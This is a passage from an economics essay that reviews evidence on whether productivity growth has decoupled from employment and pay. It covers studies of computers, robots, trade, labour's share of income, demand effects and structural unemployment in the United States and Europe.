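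This is some of the best evidence that the link between productivity and jobs weakened, but it doesn't point clearly to computers as the cause. The margins of error are wide, and none of the sums after the 1970s is distinguishable from zero. A single recession can also dominate the estimate for a decade. In the mid-1970s, demand collapsed after the oil shock, output per worker fell behind, and employment followed. That would make the two look closely linked regardless of any effect from technology. Autor and Salomons checked that business cycles did not distort the estimate for the whole period, but they did not check each decade. The timing also fits poorly with the computer explanation, because the effect was positive in the 1990s, when American firms were investing heavily in computers.

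In manufacturing, each 1 percent of productivity growth came with almost no loss of jobs in the same industry in the 1970s, but with a loss of 0.29 percent in the 2000s. Autor and Salomons suggest three possible reasons: customers may have already had all the goods they wanted, as Bessen argues; technology may have begun to replace more labour; or foreign factories may have met more of the extra demand. In *Robocalypse Now* (2017), a later draft of the same paper, they add that trade and offshoring can also raise measured productivity, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of technology.

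### More jobs but a smaller share of income

Their follow-up study, *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018), covers the same years and countries, except that Canada replaces Greece. It measures technology by total factor productivity instead. Labour's share of income is part of the formula for total factor productivity, so the two can move together for purely arithmetical reasons. To avoid this, they replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries.

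They also separate the spillovers by route. If lorry transport becomes more productive, supermarkets that use it can lower their prices and hire. Productivity growth also raises national income, and people spend the extra income on other things. The table shows the estimated effects on total employment.

| Route | Effect, percent a year |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs in the industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 |
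| Jobs in industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| Jobs in industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| Jobs created by higher national income | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.48 |

Over 37 years this comes to almost 20 percent more jobs. Employment in the sample grew about 1.3 percent a year, so productivity would account for more than a third of that growth. This is a much larger role than in the 2017 paper, although the data are almost the same.

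The estimate for higher national income is the weakest. It assumes that growth caused by technology brings as many jobs as growth in general. Autor and Salomons find that employment in an industry rises about 0.6 percent when output in the rest of the economy rises 1 percent, but they leave out their usual controls for booms and slumps in this calculation. The figure is close to Mason's estimates of how employment responds to output over the business cycle, which mostly reflect changes in demand. Galí's work suggests that growth from better technology brings fewer jobs than these estimates imply, at least for a year or so.

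Two economists criticised the study in comments published with it. John Haltiwanger noted that total factor productivity fell over the whole period in 45 percent of the American industries. Their technology can hardly have got worse, so the measure must also reflect other things. He added that firms with fast productivity growth tend to add workers, even though industries with fast productivity growth lose them. The job losses in those industries may therefore come from less successful firms that shrink or close.

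Richard Rogerson doubted that industry data could reveal economy-wide effects. Higher productivity raises wages, which makes work more attractive but also lets people afford more leisure. In a simple model where these effects cancel out, total employment doesn't depend on technology, however many jobs move between industries. He also warned that trade may have grown at the same time as productivity and affected some countries and industries more than others.

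Labour's share of income falls in industries where total factor productivity rises, and no gain elsewhere offsets the fall. The estimates imply a decline of about 10 percent over the period, or roughly 6 percentage points from an average share of 67 percent. This effect was absent in the 1970s and appeared in the 1980s. Job losses in the industries that became more productive also look larger after the 1970s, though the study has few usable years of data for the 1970s.

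One would expect such a shift if technology had begun to take over tasks instead of helping people do them. But it doesn't explain the 2000s, when the labour share fell fastest, by about 0.9 percent a year compared with 0.3 in the 1990s, because total factor productivity grew more slowly in that decade than in either of the two before. Total factor productivity also doesn't distinguish computers from other sources of progress, as Autor and Salomons acknowledge, so judging the effect of information technology requires more direct data.

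### Computers in American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. When American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, many economists thought this "Solow paradox" was over. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, using data on 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. They ranked industries by the share of their investment that went to computers and compared the computer-intensive ones with the rest.

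Output per worker grew about 10 percent more per decade in industries whose computer use was one standard deviation above average, but nearly all of this difference came from industries that make computers. Among the other 359 industries, heavier computer users gained a lead of a few percent in the late 1990s and had lost it by 2009.

They also measured how heavily 120 industries used 17 advanced technologies, such as robots that place components and computer-controlled machine tools. The heavy users did have faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but not after 1999.

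Where productivity grew faster in computer-intensive industries, it did so because the number of workers shrank faster than output. These industries' sales began to fall relative to those of other industries in the 1990s, which is odd because a factory that cuts its costs should sell at least as much as before. Official price indexes may miss improvements in quality and so understate real output, but sales not adjusted for inflation fell too.

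The relative job losses also stopped around 2000, or even reversed slightly. This timing doesn't fit the great decoupling, because Brynjolfsson and McAfee date the break in employment to about then. It fits better with Economic Policy Institute figures showing that investment in capital and software grew unusually slowly in the 2000s.

This is strong evidence that computers did not cause a surge of productivity and job losses in American factories after 2000. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because most Americans work in services, where computers may have had other effects. If nearly every industry adopted computers at the same pace, a comparison between industries would also miss any effect that computers had on all of them.

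### Routine work in Europe

In *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2016) studied how technology that replaces routine work affected jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They divided the effect into three parts. Machines took over routine tasks, which cut jobs. Cheaper production raised sales, which added jobs. People could then spend the extra income in local shops and services, which added more.

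The technology reduced employment in the middle of the skill range, but the added jobs more than made up for the loss. The size of the net gain depends on how the owners of the machines use their profits. Spending them locally creates work for waiters and builders, while saving them or spending them abroad leads to fewer local jobs. Like the estimates for national income, the positive total depends on assumptions about spending as well as on what happened to routine workers.

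### Why two studies of robots disagree

Industrial robots are a good test because they clearly replace people, and a trade body counts them by country and industry. Two well-known studies use these counts for roughly the same years, up to 2007, and reach different conclusions.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries. Industries that added more robots had faster productivity growth, higher wages and lower prices. Total hours worked did not fall measurably, but the share worked by low-skilled people did.

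Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American local labour markets. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its past mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe, so that local booms and slumps would not affect the measure. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent.

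Part of the disagreement arises because the methods count different job losses and gains. Suppose a car plant installs robots and lays off 50 people, and the town's cafés then lose 10 jobs because those people spend less. Cheaper cars leave buyers with more money, which creates 40 jobs spread almost evenly over hundreds of towns. The country has lost a net 20 jobs. A comparison between towns shows a loss of about 60, because the 40 new jobs barely affect the difference between towns. A comparison between industries shows a loss of about 50 in car-making and leaves out the café jobs.

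Neither method can measure the national total directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the gains that local comparisons leave out, and still found a net loss of jobs.

The results also differ between countries. Dauth and colleagues applied the local method to Germany and found that robots moved workers between jobs without reducing total employment or wages. Germany exports many of the goods that robots help to make, so its factories may have won sales from foreign rivals. But Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler used the same method on data from several European Union countries and found a fall in employment like the American one, though not a clear fall in wages.

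Even the American estimate is small. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which implies a fall of 0.2 points in the employment rate, or about 400,000 jobs. By comparison, the rate fell by more than five points between the end of 2006 and the middle of 2011. Robots work mainly in heavy industry, so these studies provide little evidence about office software.

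Reviews of many studies give a similar picture. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed four decades of research on several kinds of technology and concluded that new jobs have generally more than offset lost ones, although low-skilled and factory workers have done badly. They mostly counted how many studies pointed each way, which gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

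A meta-analysis by Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, *Will robots replace workers?*, instead combines the sizes of 644 estimates from 33 studies of robots and employment. They found signs that journals and researchers favour findings of job losses, and the average effect was close to zero after they corrected for this. This average is still compatible with job losses in particular places, such as the American areas that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied.

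### Displacement and new work before and after the 1980s

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tried to measure directly whether machines now take over tasks faster than new tasks appear. In *Automation and New Tasks*, they looked at how labour's share of income changed within each American industry over five-year periods, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital. They treated an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. The table shows the effects on total pay per head of population, in percent a year.

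| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity growth | about +2.4 | about +1.5 |

Displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled each other out in the first 40 years, but in the next 30 displacement was twice as large as reinstatement. This is the most direct support for the idea that technology became worse for workers. However, the balance between the two worsened by only about 0.3 points a year, while the contribution of productivity growth fell by about 0.9 points. By these figures, slower productivity growth held back pay more than the change in the kind of technology did.

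The method also counts anything that lowers labour's share as displacement. If firms gain market power and raise prices, or unions lose bargaining power, labour's share falls without a machine taking over any task. Moving the labour-intensive part of production abroad has the same effect. The figures also measure total pay, so they show the effect on jobs only if wages don't change in response.

Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured new work by comparing the job titles in successive editions of the index the US Census Bureau uses to classify occupations, so their measure does not rely on the labour share. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, most new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent,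 in low-paid services.

They also matched patent texts to occupation descriptions, to separate inventions that do a worker's tasks from inventions that make the worker's output more useful. Demand shifted away from occupations exposed to the task-replacing kind, and the shift grew larger after 1980. The gains from the other kind did not grow to match. These results agree with Acemoglu and Restrepo's on the direction of change, though they come from quite different data. Because the study compares occupations with one another, it is better evidence that demand moved away from middle-paid workers than that the country ended up with fewer jobs.

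### Imports and offshoring

Competition from foreign factories could produce much of the evidence that people attribute to computers. Suppose an industry has two factories with 100 workers each, and one makes 300 chairs a day while the other makes 200. Together they make 2.5 chairs per worker. Cheap imports then force the less productive factory to close. Output falls by 40 percent and employment by 50 percent, but output per worker rises by 20 percent, to 3 chairs, without any new machines. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same combination of rising productivity, falling output and faster-falling employment in computer-intensive factories, but they did not test whether imports caused it.

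The effects of trade and technology are easier to separate by comparing places than by comparing industries. In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared American local labour markets between 1980 and 2007. Some areas made goods that China began to export, while others had many routine jobs that computers could do. Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall, especially in manufacturing and among people without degrees. Areas with many routine jobs lost middle-paid jobs but gained others, and their total employment did not fall.

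The timing also supports trade as a cause of weak American hiring after 2000, when Chinese imports surged. Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimate that these imports led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is several times the estimate for robots, but only about a third of the seven million jobs that Bernstein calculated were missing by 2007 because of slow output growth. The import and slow-growth estimates may partly overlap, since imports also reduce domestic output.

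Chinese imports were still too small in the 1980s to explain why the link between productivity and jobs looks weaker in that decade than in the 1970s. The local comparisons leave out benefits that reach the whole country, such as lower prices for consumers and for firms that buy imported parts, so the national loss may be smaller.

Robots and trade seem to be separate causes of job losses, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas most exposed to robots were mostly not the ones most exposed to imports from China or Mexico. The effects of computers and offshoring are harder to separate. A firm needs information technology to send designs to a supplier abroad and track the shipments online, but the jobs it moves will appear in the data as losses to trade.

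## Did pay fall behind productivity, and did weak demand then hold back jobs?

Software and imports can remove jobs and also hold down the pay of workers who keep theirs. Some economists argue that low pay then led to further job losses, because workers had less to spend. This argument holds only if pay fell behind productivity and nothing else replaced the lost spending.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee plotted pay and jobs on one chart, but either can fall behind productivity without the other. Suppose output per hour rises 2 percent a year in two countries. In the first, hourly pay is flat and hours worked grow 1.5 percent a year, so pay falls behind productivity but growth is not jobless. In the second, hourly pay rises 2 percent a year and hours worked are flat, so growth is jobless even though pay keeps up. The United States in the 1980s and 1990s looked more like the first country.

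### Whose pay, and which prices?

The pay gap is growth in output per hour minus growth in hourly pay, where pay includes benefits such as health insurance and is adjusted for inflation. *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021) measures it in several ways. From 1976 to 2019, American output per hour grew 1.3 percent a year, after subtracting the output needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines. The table shows annual percentage growth in hourly pay over the same years, adjusted for inflation with three price indexes.

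| | Prices of what the country produces | Consumer spending index (PCE) | Consumer price index (CPI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pay | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Median pay | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Average pay kept up with productivity when adjusted for inflation with the PCE index. Median pay, the pay of the worker in the middle, grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity when adjusted with the CPI. Over 43 years, productivity rose by about 74 percent and median pay by about 19 percent.

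Price indexes matter because workers don't buy the same things they make. Suppose a factory makes 3 percent more computers an hour, the price of a computer stays the same, and the factory raises pay by 3 percent. Its workers' share of its sales doesn't change. But if the things they buy, such as food and housing, cost 1 percent more, their pay buys only about 2 percent more. CPI inflation also tends to be higher than PCE inflation, partly because the CPI makes less allowance for people switching to cheaper goods.

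The choice between average and median pay matters more. When pay is adjusted for the prices of what the country produces, average pay fell behind productivity by 0.1 points a year, and median pay fell behind average pay by 0.6 points. So most of the gap between median pay and productivity is between typical and highly paid workers, rather than between workers and owners of capital.

The best-known chart of the gap, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap*, uses the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of the private workforce. Productivity and pay both start at 100 in early 1948. By early 1973 productivity had reached 215 and pay 194, and by the third quarter of 2026 they had reached 425 and 254. These workers' pay was slightly lower in mid-1995 than in early 1972.

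The Heritage Foundation's *Workers' Compensation* objects that such charts compare some workers' pay with everyone's productivity, leave out the pay of the self-employed and use mismatched price indexes. On matched measures, it finds that productivity rose 81 percent from 1973 and average pay 78 percent. The point about prices is fair, but comparing typical pay with total productivity is the right way to judge whether most workers shared in the growth. It is a mistake only for judging whether employers' total pay bill kept up.

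### Labour's share of income

The labour share is average pay divided by output per hour in the same prices, so it doesn't require choosing a price index. In American nonfarm business it was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The labor share stayed near 63 percent for much of the post-war period and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s (*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026). It averaged 61.7 percent in the 1990s and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). If workers still received 61.7 percent of today's output, average hourly pay would be about 17 percent higher. That assumes output would be the same, which would not hold if lower pay has weakened demand.

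The labour share has continued to fall over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported that it was already at a record low of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share can fall without lower earnings or fewer workers, contrary to what the labour economist Raymond Robertson argued in that article. Over the following year, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation and hours worked rose 0.2 percent, but output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Those rates of pay and productivity growth would on their own lower a share of 53.8 percent to 52.9 percent.

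The New York Fed's economists found that the declines in labour's share of income since the 2001, 2007–09 and 2020 recessions came almost entirely from falls within industries, rather than from output shifting towards industries where the share is lower. This fits Autor and Salomons' finding that labour's share falls in industries where productivity rises, though weaker unions or greater market power could produce the same pattern. Before 2000, the share usually fell in the early years of a recovery and rose again later, but it did not rise much in the expansions after 2001 and 2009.

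The labour share counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, so it can't show how typical workers are doing. Bernstein warns in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the share could rise because the highest earners pulled ahead while low earners fell behind.

### Eight countries since 1950

Gil-Alana and Škare (2018), in *Testing the great decoupling*, examined whether pay fell behind productivity in eight economies between 1950 and 2014. They used two methods designed for series that drift over time, because such drift had made Škare and Škare's rolling correlations unreliable.

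Fractional integration measures how long the effect of a surprise lasts, using a number called d. The effect dies out quickly if d is 0 and never fades if d is 1, in which case the series is a random walk. Older tests allow only those two values, while fractional integration also allows values in between. If pay fell 10 percent behind productivity in a single year, about 1.8 points of that gap would remain after ten years with d at 0.5, and about 5.4 points would remain with d at 0.8.

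A cointegration test checks whether two drifting series stay tied together. Pay and productivity may each have a d near 1, but if the gap between them has a clearly lower d, pay tends to return towards productivity. If the gap has a d of 1 or more, pay does not tend to return, and the two have decoupled.

Gil-Alana and Škare conclude that productivity grew faster than pay after 1980 in Europe as well as in the United States, Canada and Japan. The gap was largest in the United States and Japan and smallest in Norway and Germany. It was wider in countries with stagnating minimum wages, policies of wage restraint and fast growth in total factor productivity. The study covers only eight countries, too few to tell which of these factors mattered, since countries differ in many other ways.

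The result for Europe is also less certain than the one for the United States and Japan. Škare and Škare covered the same years and found that after 2000 pay lagged behind productivity in the United States and Japan but kept up in the European Union countries they studied. They measured pay in manufacturing.

Whether pay fell behind productivity in China depends on whether both are measured per worker or per hour. Gil-Alana, Škare and Claudio-Quiroga (2020), in *Innovation and knowledge as drivers of the 'great decoupling' in China*, found that between 1952 and 1990 output per worker rose 146 percent and the average wage 84 percent. Per hour, output rose 154 percent and the wage 198 percent, so pay rose faster than productivity, though they warn that the hourly figures may mislead. Their estimate of d for China's labour share was 0.96, with a margin from 0.85 to 1.14, which is compatible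 with changes that fade slowly or last forever.

### Does pay still respond to productivity?

Even a wide gap doesn't prove that workers have stopped benefiting from productivity growth. Greenspon and his co-authors compare pay to water in a bucket and productivity growth to the hose filling it. The water may fail to rise because the hose leaks, meaning that productivity growth isn't fully reaching pay, or because the bucket has a hole, meaning that something else is pulling pay down. Faster productivity growth helps if the bucket has a hole, but may do nothing if the hose leaks badly enough.

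Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had tested this in 2019 with a simple equation:

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth

Each extra point of productivity growth adds a full point to pay growth if β is 1 and nothing if β is 0. When β is 1, anything that holds pay back shows up in α. They averaged growth over three years because firms are slow to adjust pay, and allowed for unemployment because workers find it harder to bargain when jobs are scarce. For the United States they found a β close to 1, even for typical workers.

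The 2021 update gives lower figures. An extra point of productivity growth was associated with 0.6 to 0.8 points of extra growth in average pay and 0.5 to 0.7 points in median pay. If productivity growth were one point higher for ten years, median pay would be roughly 5 to 7 percent higher than otherwise. Slowing technology to protect workers would therefore probably lower their pay.

The explanation for the gap between pay and productivity depends a good deal on β. By the PCE index, median pay grew 0.6 points a year more slowly than productivity. If β is 1, other forces, such as weaker unions or foreign competition, must account for the whole gap. If β is 0.6, productivity growth of 1.3 percent adds only about 0.8 points to pay growth, so incomplete pass-through accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.6 points. The data don't settle which value is closer, because the margins of error often include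 1 and errors in measuring productivity tend to push the estimate down.

The link between productivity and pay is weaker in Canada. Greenspon and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 0.7 for average pay and find no link for median pay, though their data on Canadian median pay are poor. They suspect that pay in a small, open economy depends partly on conditions abroad. Estimates for individual regions of the United States, which are about as open to their neighbours as Canada is, are similarly low.

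The Economic Policy Institute, whose economists blame policy for the gap, replied to the 2019 work in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. It reported that a small change in how the equation handles unemployment substantially weakens some of the results. Josh Bivens, the institute's research director, accepts that typical workers need productivity growth to get healthy pay rises. Bivens disagrees mostly about the future, expecting employers to keep finding new ways to hold wages down unless policy stops them.

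### How low pay could cost jobs

People who live on wages spend a larger share of their income than people who live on profits. Suppose a country's output is £1,000, of which workers receive £600 and spend 90 percent, while owners receive £400 and spend 40 percent. Together they buy £700 of the output, and investing firms, the government and foreign customers buy the other £300.

Now the labour share falls to 55 percent, perhaps because productivity rose and pay did not. At the old level of output, consumers would buy only £675. Firms can't sell everything they make, so they cut production, which cuts incomes and spending again. If the other £300 of spending does not change, output settles at about £923, almost 8 percent lower. Firms then need about 8 percent fewer workers, and fewer still if output per worker keeps rising. Spending is too low for other firms to hire all the workers replaced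 by new machines.

Structuralist and post-Keynesian economists hold versions of this view. Compagnucci and colleagues, for example, link weak employment growth to pay falling behind productivity. Most economists think demand causes booms and slumps, while technology and the supply of workers set long-run growth. Post-Keynesians think demand also sets long-run growth, and that nothing automatically returns an economy to full employment.

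Some economists add that low pay slows productivity growth. Fontanari and Palumbo argue in *Permanent Scars* that high wages push firms to buy labour-saving machines and organise work better, while cheap labour removes that pressure. Using data on 19 branches of American manufacturing from 1950 to 2018, they found that higher wages raised productivity growth and that productivity suffered when a larger share of the unemployed had been out of work for a long time.

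This addition is hard to reconcile with the claim that weak demand held back jobs. If low pay slows productivity growth, firms need more workers for any given output. Weak demand would then lead to many badly paid, unproductive jobs rather than jobless growth, though workers might be no better off.

### Does the evidence fit?

The timing after 2000 fits the demand argument fairly well. The American labour share began its long decline, and hours worked grew much more slowly, mostly because output growth slowed. But imports from China also surged in those years, and they could have both lowered labour's share and cut factory jobs, even if workers' spending was not weak.

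The two decades before 2000 fit poorly with the idea that lagging pay weakened demand and held back jobs. Adjusted for inflation using the CPI, American median pay did not grow between 1976 and 1997, while productivity grew 1.2 percent a year. On that view, this should have been the worst period for jobs, but employment grew strongly and unemployment fell from its peak in the early 1980s to about 4 percent in 2000.

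Comparisons between countries don't support the argument well either. Germany had one of the smallest gaps between pay and productivity, yet it lost jobs between 1973 and 1987 while the United States added them. If Maddison is right that Europe's high unemployment came mainly from the fight against inflation, demand there was weak for a reason other than low pay. Japan fits the argument better, with a large gap and slow job growth from the 1990s.

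Causation can also run from unemployment to pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) lists tolerance of high unemployment among the policies that held wages down, along with a neglected minimum wage and weak protection for unions. Weak demand could then cause both low pay and few jobs, even if low pay did not reduce spending.

### Can other spending fill the gap?

Mainstream economists usually reply that central banks can make up for lost consumption. In the example, investment, government spending and exports need to rise only from £300 to £325 to restore output to £1,000. When unemployment rises and inflation is low, a central bank can cut interest rates so that firms invest more and households borrow to buy houses and cars. A government can cut taxes or spend more. Higher profits may also lead firms to invest, and lower labour costs may help them export, although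 countries cannot all gain exports from one another at once.

This reply explains how the United States could have low unemployment in the late 1990s despite stagnant median pay. It is weaker for the years after 2008, when interest rates were already close to zero. Government spending could still have filled the gap, but only if governments chose to spend. Post-Keynesians can also point out that borrowers have to repay their debts, and that spending funded by borrowing can stop suddenly, as it did when the housing bubble collapsed.

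A low labour share does not always come with weak output growth, however. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American nonfarm business output grew 2.6 percent, close to its average since late 2019, while the labour share fell to its record low. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) attribute the productivity gains to heavy investment and to workers staying longer in their jobs. They attribute the weak growth in real pay to inflation. The demand argument is that slow output growth holds back jobs, so it can't explain much of why hours rose only 0.2 percent that year.

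## Has jobless growth caused structural unemployment?

Jobless growth could cause structural unemployment, which extra spending can't cure, if technology removed one kind of job and created others that the same people couldn't do. There is little evidence that this has happened. European unemployment stayed high for decades after 1973, but it followed a slowdown in productivity growth, and workers were no worse matched to the available jobs than before. American unemployment after 2008 turned out to be mostly cyclical. The most lasting loss of work in the United States has been among men who stopped looking for jobs, whom the unemployment rate excludes.

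### How economists tell the two apart

One method of detecting structural unemployment uses the Beveridge curve, which plots unemployment against job vacancies. In a slump, firms advertise fewer jobs and unemployment rises, so the economy moves along the curve. If unemployment rises while firms advertise as many jobs as before, the curve has shifted outwards, and something is stopping the unemployed from filling the vacancies. The cause could be a lack of skills, but unemployed people might also be searching less hard, or firms might be choosier.

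A mismatch index tests more directly whether the unemployed are looking in the wrong places. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, use one whose simplest version is:

mismatch = 1 − sum over occupations of √(share of vacancies × share of unemployed)

Suppose a country has only two occupations:

| | Unemployed | Vacancies | √(product of shares) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | 80 | 20 | 0.4 |
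| Nurses | 20 | 80 | 0.4 |

The index is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, so employers make 20 percent fewer hires than they would if the unemployed were spread across occupations in the same proportions as vacancies. If they would otherwise hire 30 of the 100 unemployed each month, they hire 24. With 1.5 percent of workers losing their jobs each month, unemployment settles at about 5.9 percent. Without mismatch it would settle at about 3.9 percent, partly because each job seeker would face less competition.

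If a recession halves vacancies in both occupations, the shares stay the same and so does the index. But if it hits building first, the index rises for a while even though the cause is weak demand.

Economists also estimate the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. Suppose inflation falls by half a point a year for each point of unemployment above that rate. If unemployment is 10 percent, the estimated rate is 8 percent when inflation is falling by one point a year and 10 percent when inflation is steady. The estimate reflects every obstacle to lower unemployment, including wage bargaining, but doesn't distinguish between them.

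### Europe after 1973

Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, set out how far European unemployment had risen, in percent:

| | 1961–70 | 1976–80 | 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| France | 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| West Germany | 0.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| United States | 4.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Demand was weak in the 1980s because European governments cut their deficits while central banks kept interest rates high. Yet inflation had stopped falling in Britain and Germany. In Britain it rose from 4.4 percent in 1984 to 5.5 percent in 1985, even though about 12 percent of the labour force was out of work. Richard Layard and co-authors estimated that the unemployment rate consistent with steady inflation had risen between 1967–70 and 1981–83 from 2.4 to 9.2 percent in Britain, from 1.3 to 6.2 percent in Germany and from 2.2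 to 6.9 percent in France. Actual unemployment in 1981–83 averaged 10.5 percent in Britain, 6.7 percent in Germany and 8.4 percent in France, so by this measure most unemployment was structural.

Mismatch does not explain the long rise in British unemployment. An index of mismatch between occupations, calculated with a different formula from the one above, was 41 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1982, while unemployment rose from 2.3 to 12.8 percent. Mismatch between industries rose in 1981 and 1982, but unemployment had started rising well before then.

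Rapid automation does not fit the evidence either, since British total factor productivity growth slowed from about 3 percent a year in the late 1960s to about 1.5 percent in the late 1970s. The slow adjustment of pay claims that Landmann describes could explain why unemployment rose, but probably not why it stayed high. Blanchard and Summers found it implausible that workers could take more than a decade to notice that productivity had slowed.

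Other economists blamed Europe's institutions, such as generous unemployment benefits, high taxes on employment and strong job protection, but much of this already existed when unemployment was low. British benefits replaced 48 percent of earnings in 1965 and 50 percent in 1981. Blanchard (2004) points out in *Explaining European Unemployment* that people in the 1960s talked of a European unemployment miracle.

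Blanchard and Justin Wolfers later combined the two explanations. In their account, the same shocks hit every country, and institutions determine how much unemployment results and how long it lasts. Bertola (2016), in *European Unemployment Revisited*, re-estimated their model for 20 rich countries. On the original data, a shock that raises unemployment by 3 percentage points in a typical country would raise it by about 3.9 points in a country where benefits replace 10 percentage points more of earnings. With data up to about 2015, the increase in the country with higher benefits would be about 3.3 points.

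The model fits the recent data less well. In the model, faster productivity growth lowers unemployment, but when Bertola dropped the early years from the data, it went with higher unemployment. This result could support pessimism about technology, but it could equally come from the crisis after 2008, when countries such as Spain lost huge numbers of low-productivity construction jobs, which would push up measured productivity and unemployment together. Bertola thinks flows of capital between countries help to explain the swings.

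### Unemployment that feeds on itself

Blanchard and Summers proposed a different answer, hysteresis, in which high unemployment raises the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain. A slump then turns cyclical unemployment into structural unemployment, even without new technology or a change in the law. They considered three ways this could happen.

Firms that invest less in a slump may end up with too few machines and buildings to employ everyone. Blanchard and Summers doubted that this mattered much, since many countries reached full employment soon after the Second World War despite having lost much of their civilian capital. People who are out of work for a long time may also lose skills or give up looking for a job. Blanchard and Summers found this explanation more likely, but thought it was probably not enough to account for the scale of unemployment.

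They put most weight on wage bargaining. Suppose a firm employs 100 people and a slump cuts the number to 90. Those 90 then negotiate pay with their own jobs in mind. When orders recover, they ask for a wage at which the firm wants to keep 90 workers, so the recovery goes into higher pay and the other ten stay unemployed. In the extreme version of the model, only surprises change employment, and each change lasts until another surprise reverses it.

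Using about a century of data, Blanchard and Summers estimated that 93 percent of any gap between unemployment and its average remained a year later in Britain, and 90 percent in the United States. At those rates, about half of a rise in British unemployment would remain after ten years, and about a third of a rise in American unemployment. But the averages hide a few large shifts, such as the Depression of the 1930s. After a decade in which American unemployment might easily have looked structural, it fell drastically in 1939 and 1940, mostly because demand rose. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that more spending can't reduce unemployment.

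Much of Europe's unemployment eventually went away. Bertola dates the end of its persistence to about the turn of the century. Rates fell and converged, then surged and diverged in the crisis that followed 2008. The euro area rate fell from a peak of 12.1 percent in January 2013 to 6.1 percent in February 2025, according to FXEmpire's *Euro Area Unemployment Rate*. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) gives rates for October 2026 of 4.1 percent in Germany, 8.3 in France, 6.5 in Italy and 10.3 in Spain. Germany has reversed a little over half of its increase between the 1960s and 1985, and France about a quarter. The comparison is rough because definitions have changed and the earlier German figures cover only the west.

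Germany made its unemployment benefits less generous in the 2000s, which fits the institutional explanation. Computers spread through both countries in these decades, so a general effect of information technology can't explain such different outcomes.

### The American argument after 2008

American unemployment rose from an average of 4.6 percent in 2006 to 10 percent in October 2009, and it was still above 8 percent three years later. Many commentators concluded that it had become structural. Over half of the jobs lost in the recession were in construction and manufacturing, and unemployed builders could not easily become nurses. House prices had collapsed, so some owners might have refused to sell at a loss and move to where the jobs were. The Beveridge curve had also shifted, with unemployment 2 to 3 percentage points higher than its old relationship with vacancies implied.

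Şahin and colleagues measured how much of the 5.4-point rise came from mismatch. They compared actual hiring with what would have happened if someone could move the unemployed between industries, occupations or counties at no cost:

| Mismatch between | Rise in unemployment explained, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Industries | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Detailed occupations | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Counties | 0.1 |

The lower figures allow for some industries and occupations being more productive or easier to hire in than others. The largest estimate, 1.6 points, is just under a third of the total. The estimates are too high in one respect, because retraining a builder as a nurse takes time and money, so even a perfectly run labour market would have some of this mismatch. They may also be too low, because the index counts a programmer with outdated skills as a good match for any programming vacancy. Mismatch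 may also lead firms to advertise jobs in the wrong fields, which Şahin and colleagues estimate could add as much as half a point.

Their results put a rough limit on how much the loss of routine jobs contributed. When they grouped occupations only by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, mismatch explained about 0.7 percentage points of the rise in unemployment. Mismatch explained a larger share of the increase for college graduates (24 percent) than for people who had not finished high school (12 percent), which doesn't fit well with the idea that the least educated had been left behind.

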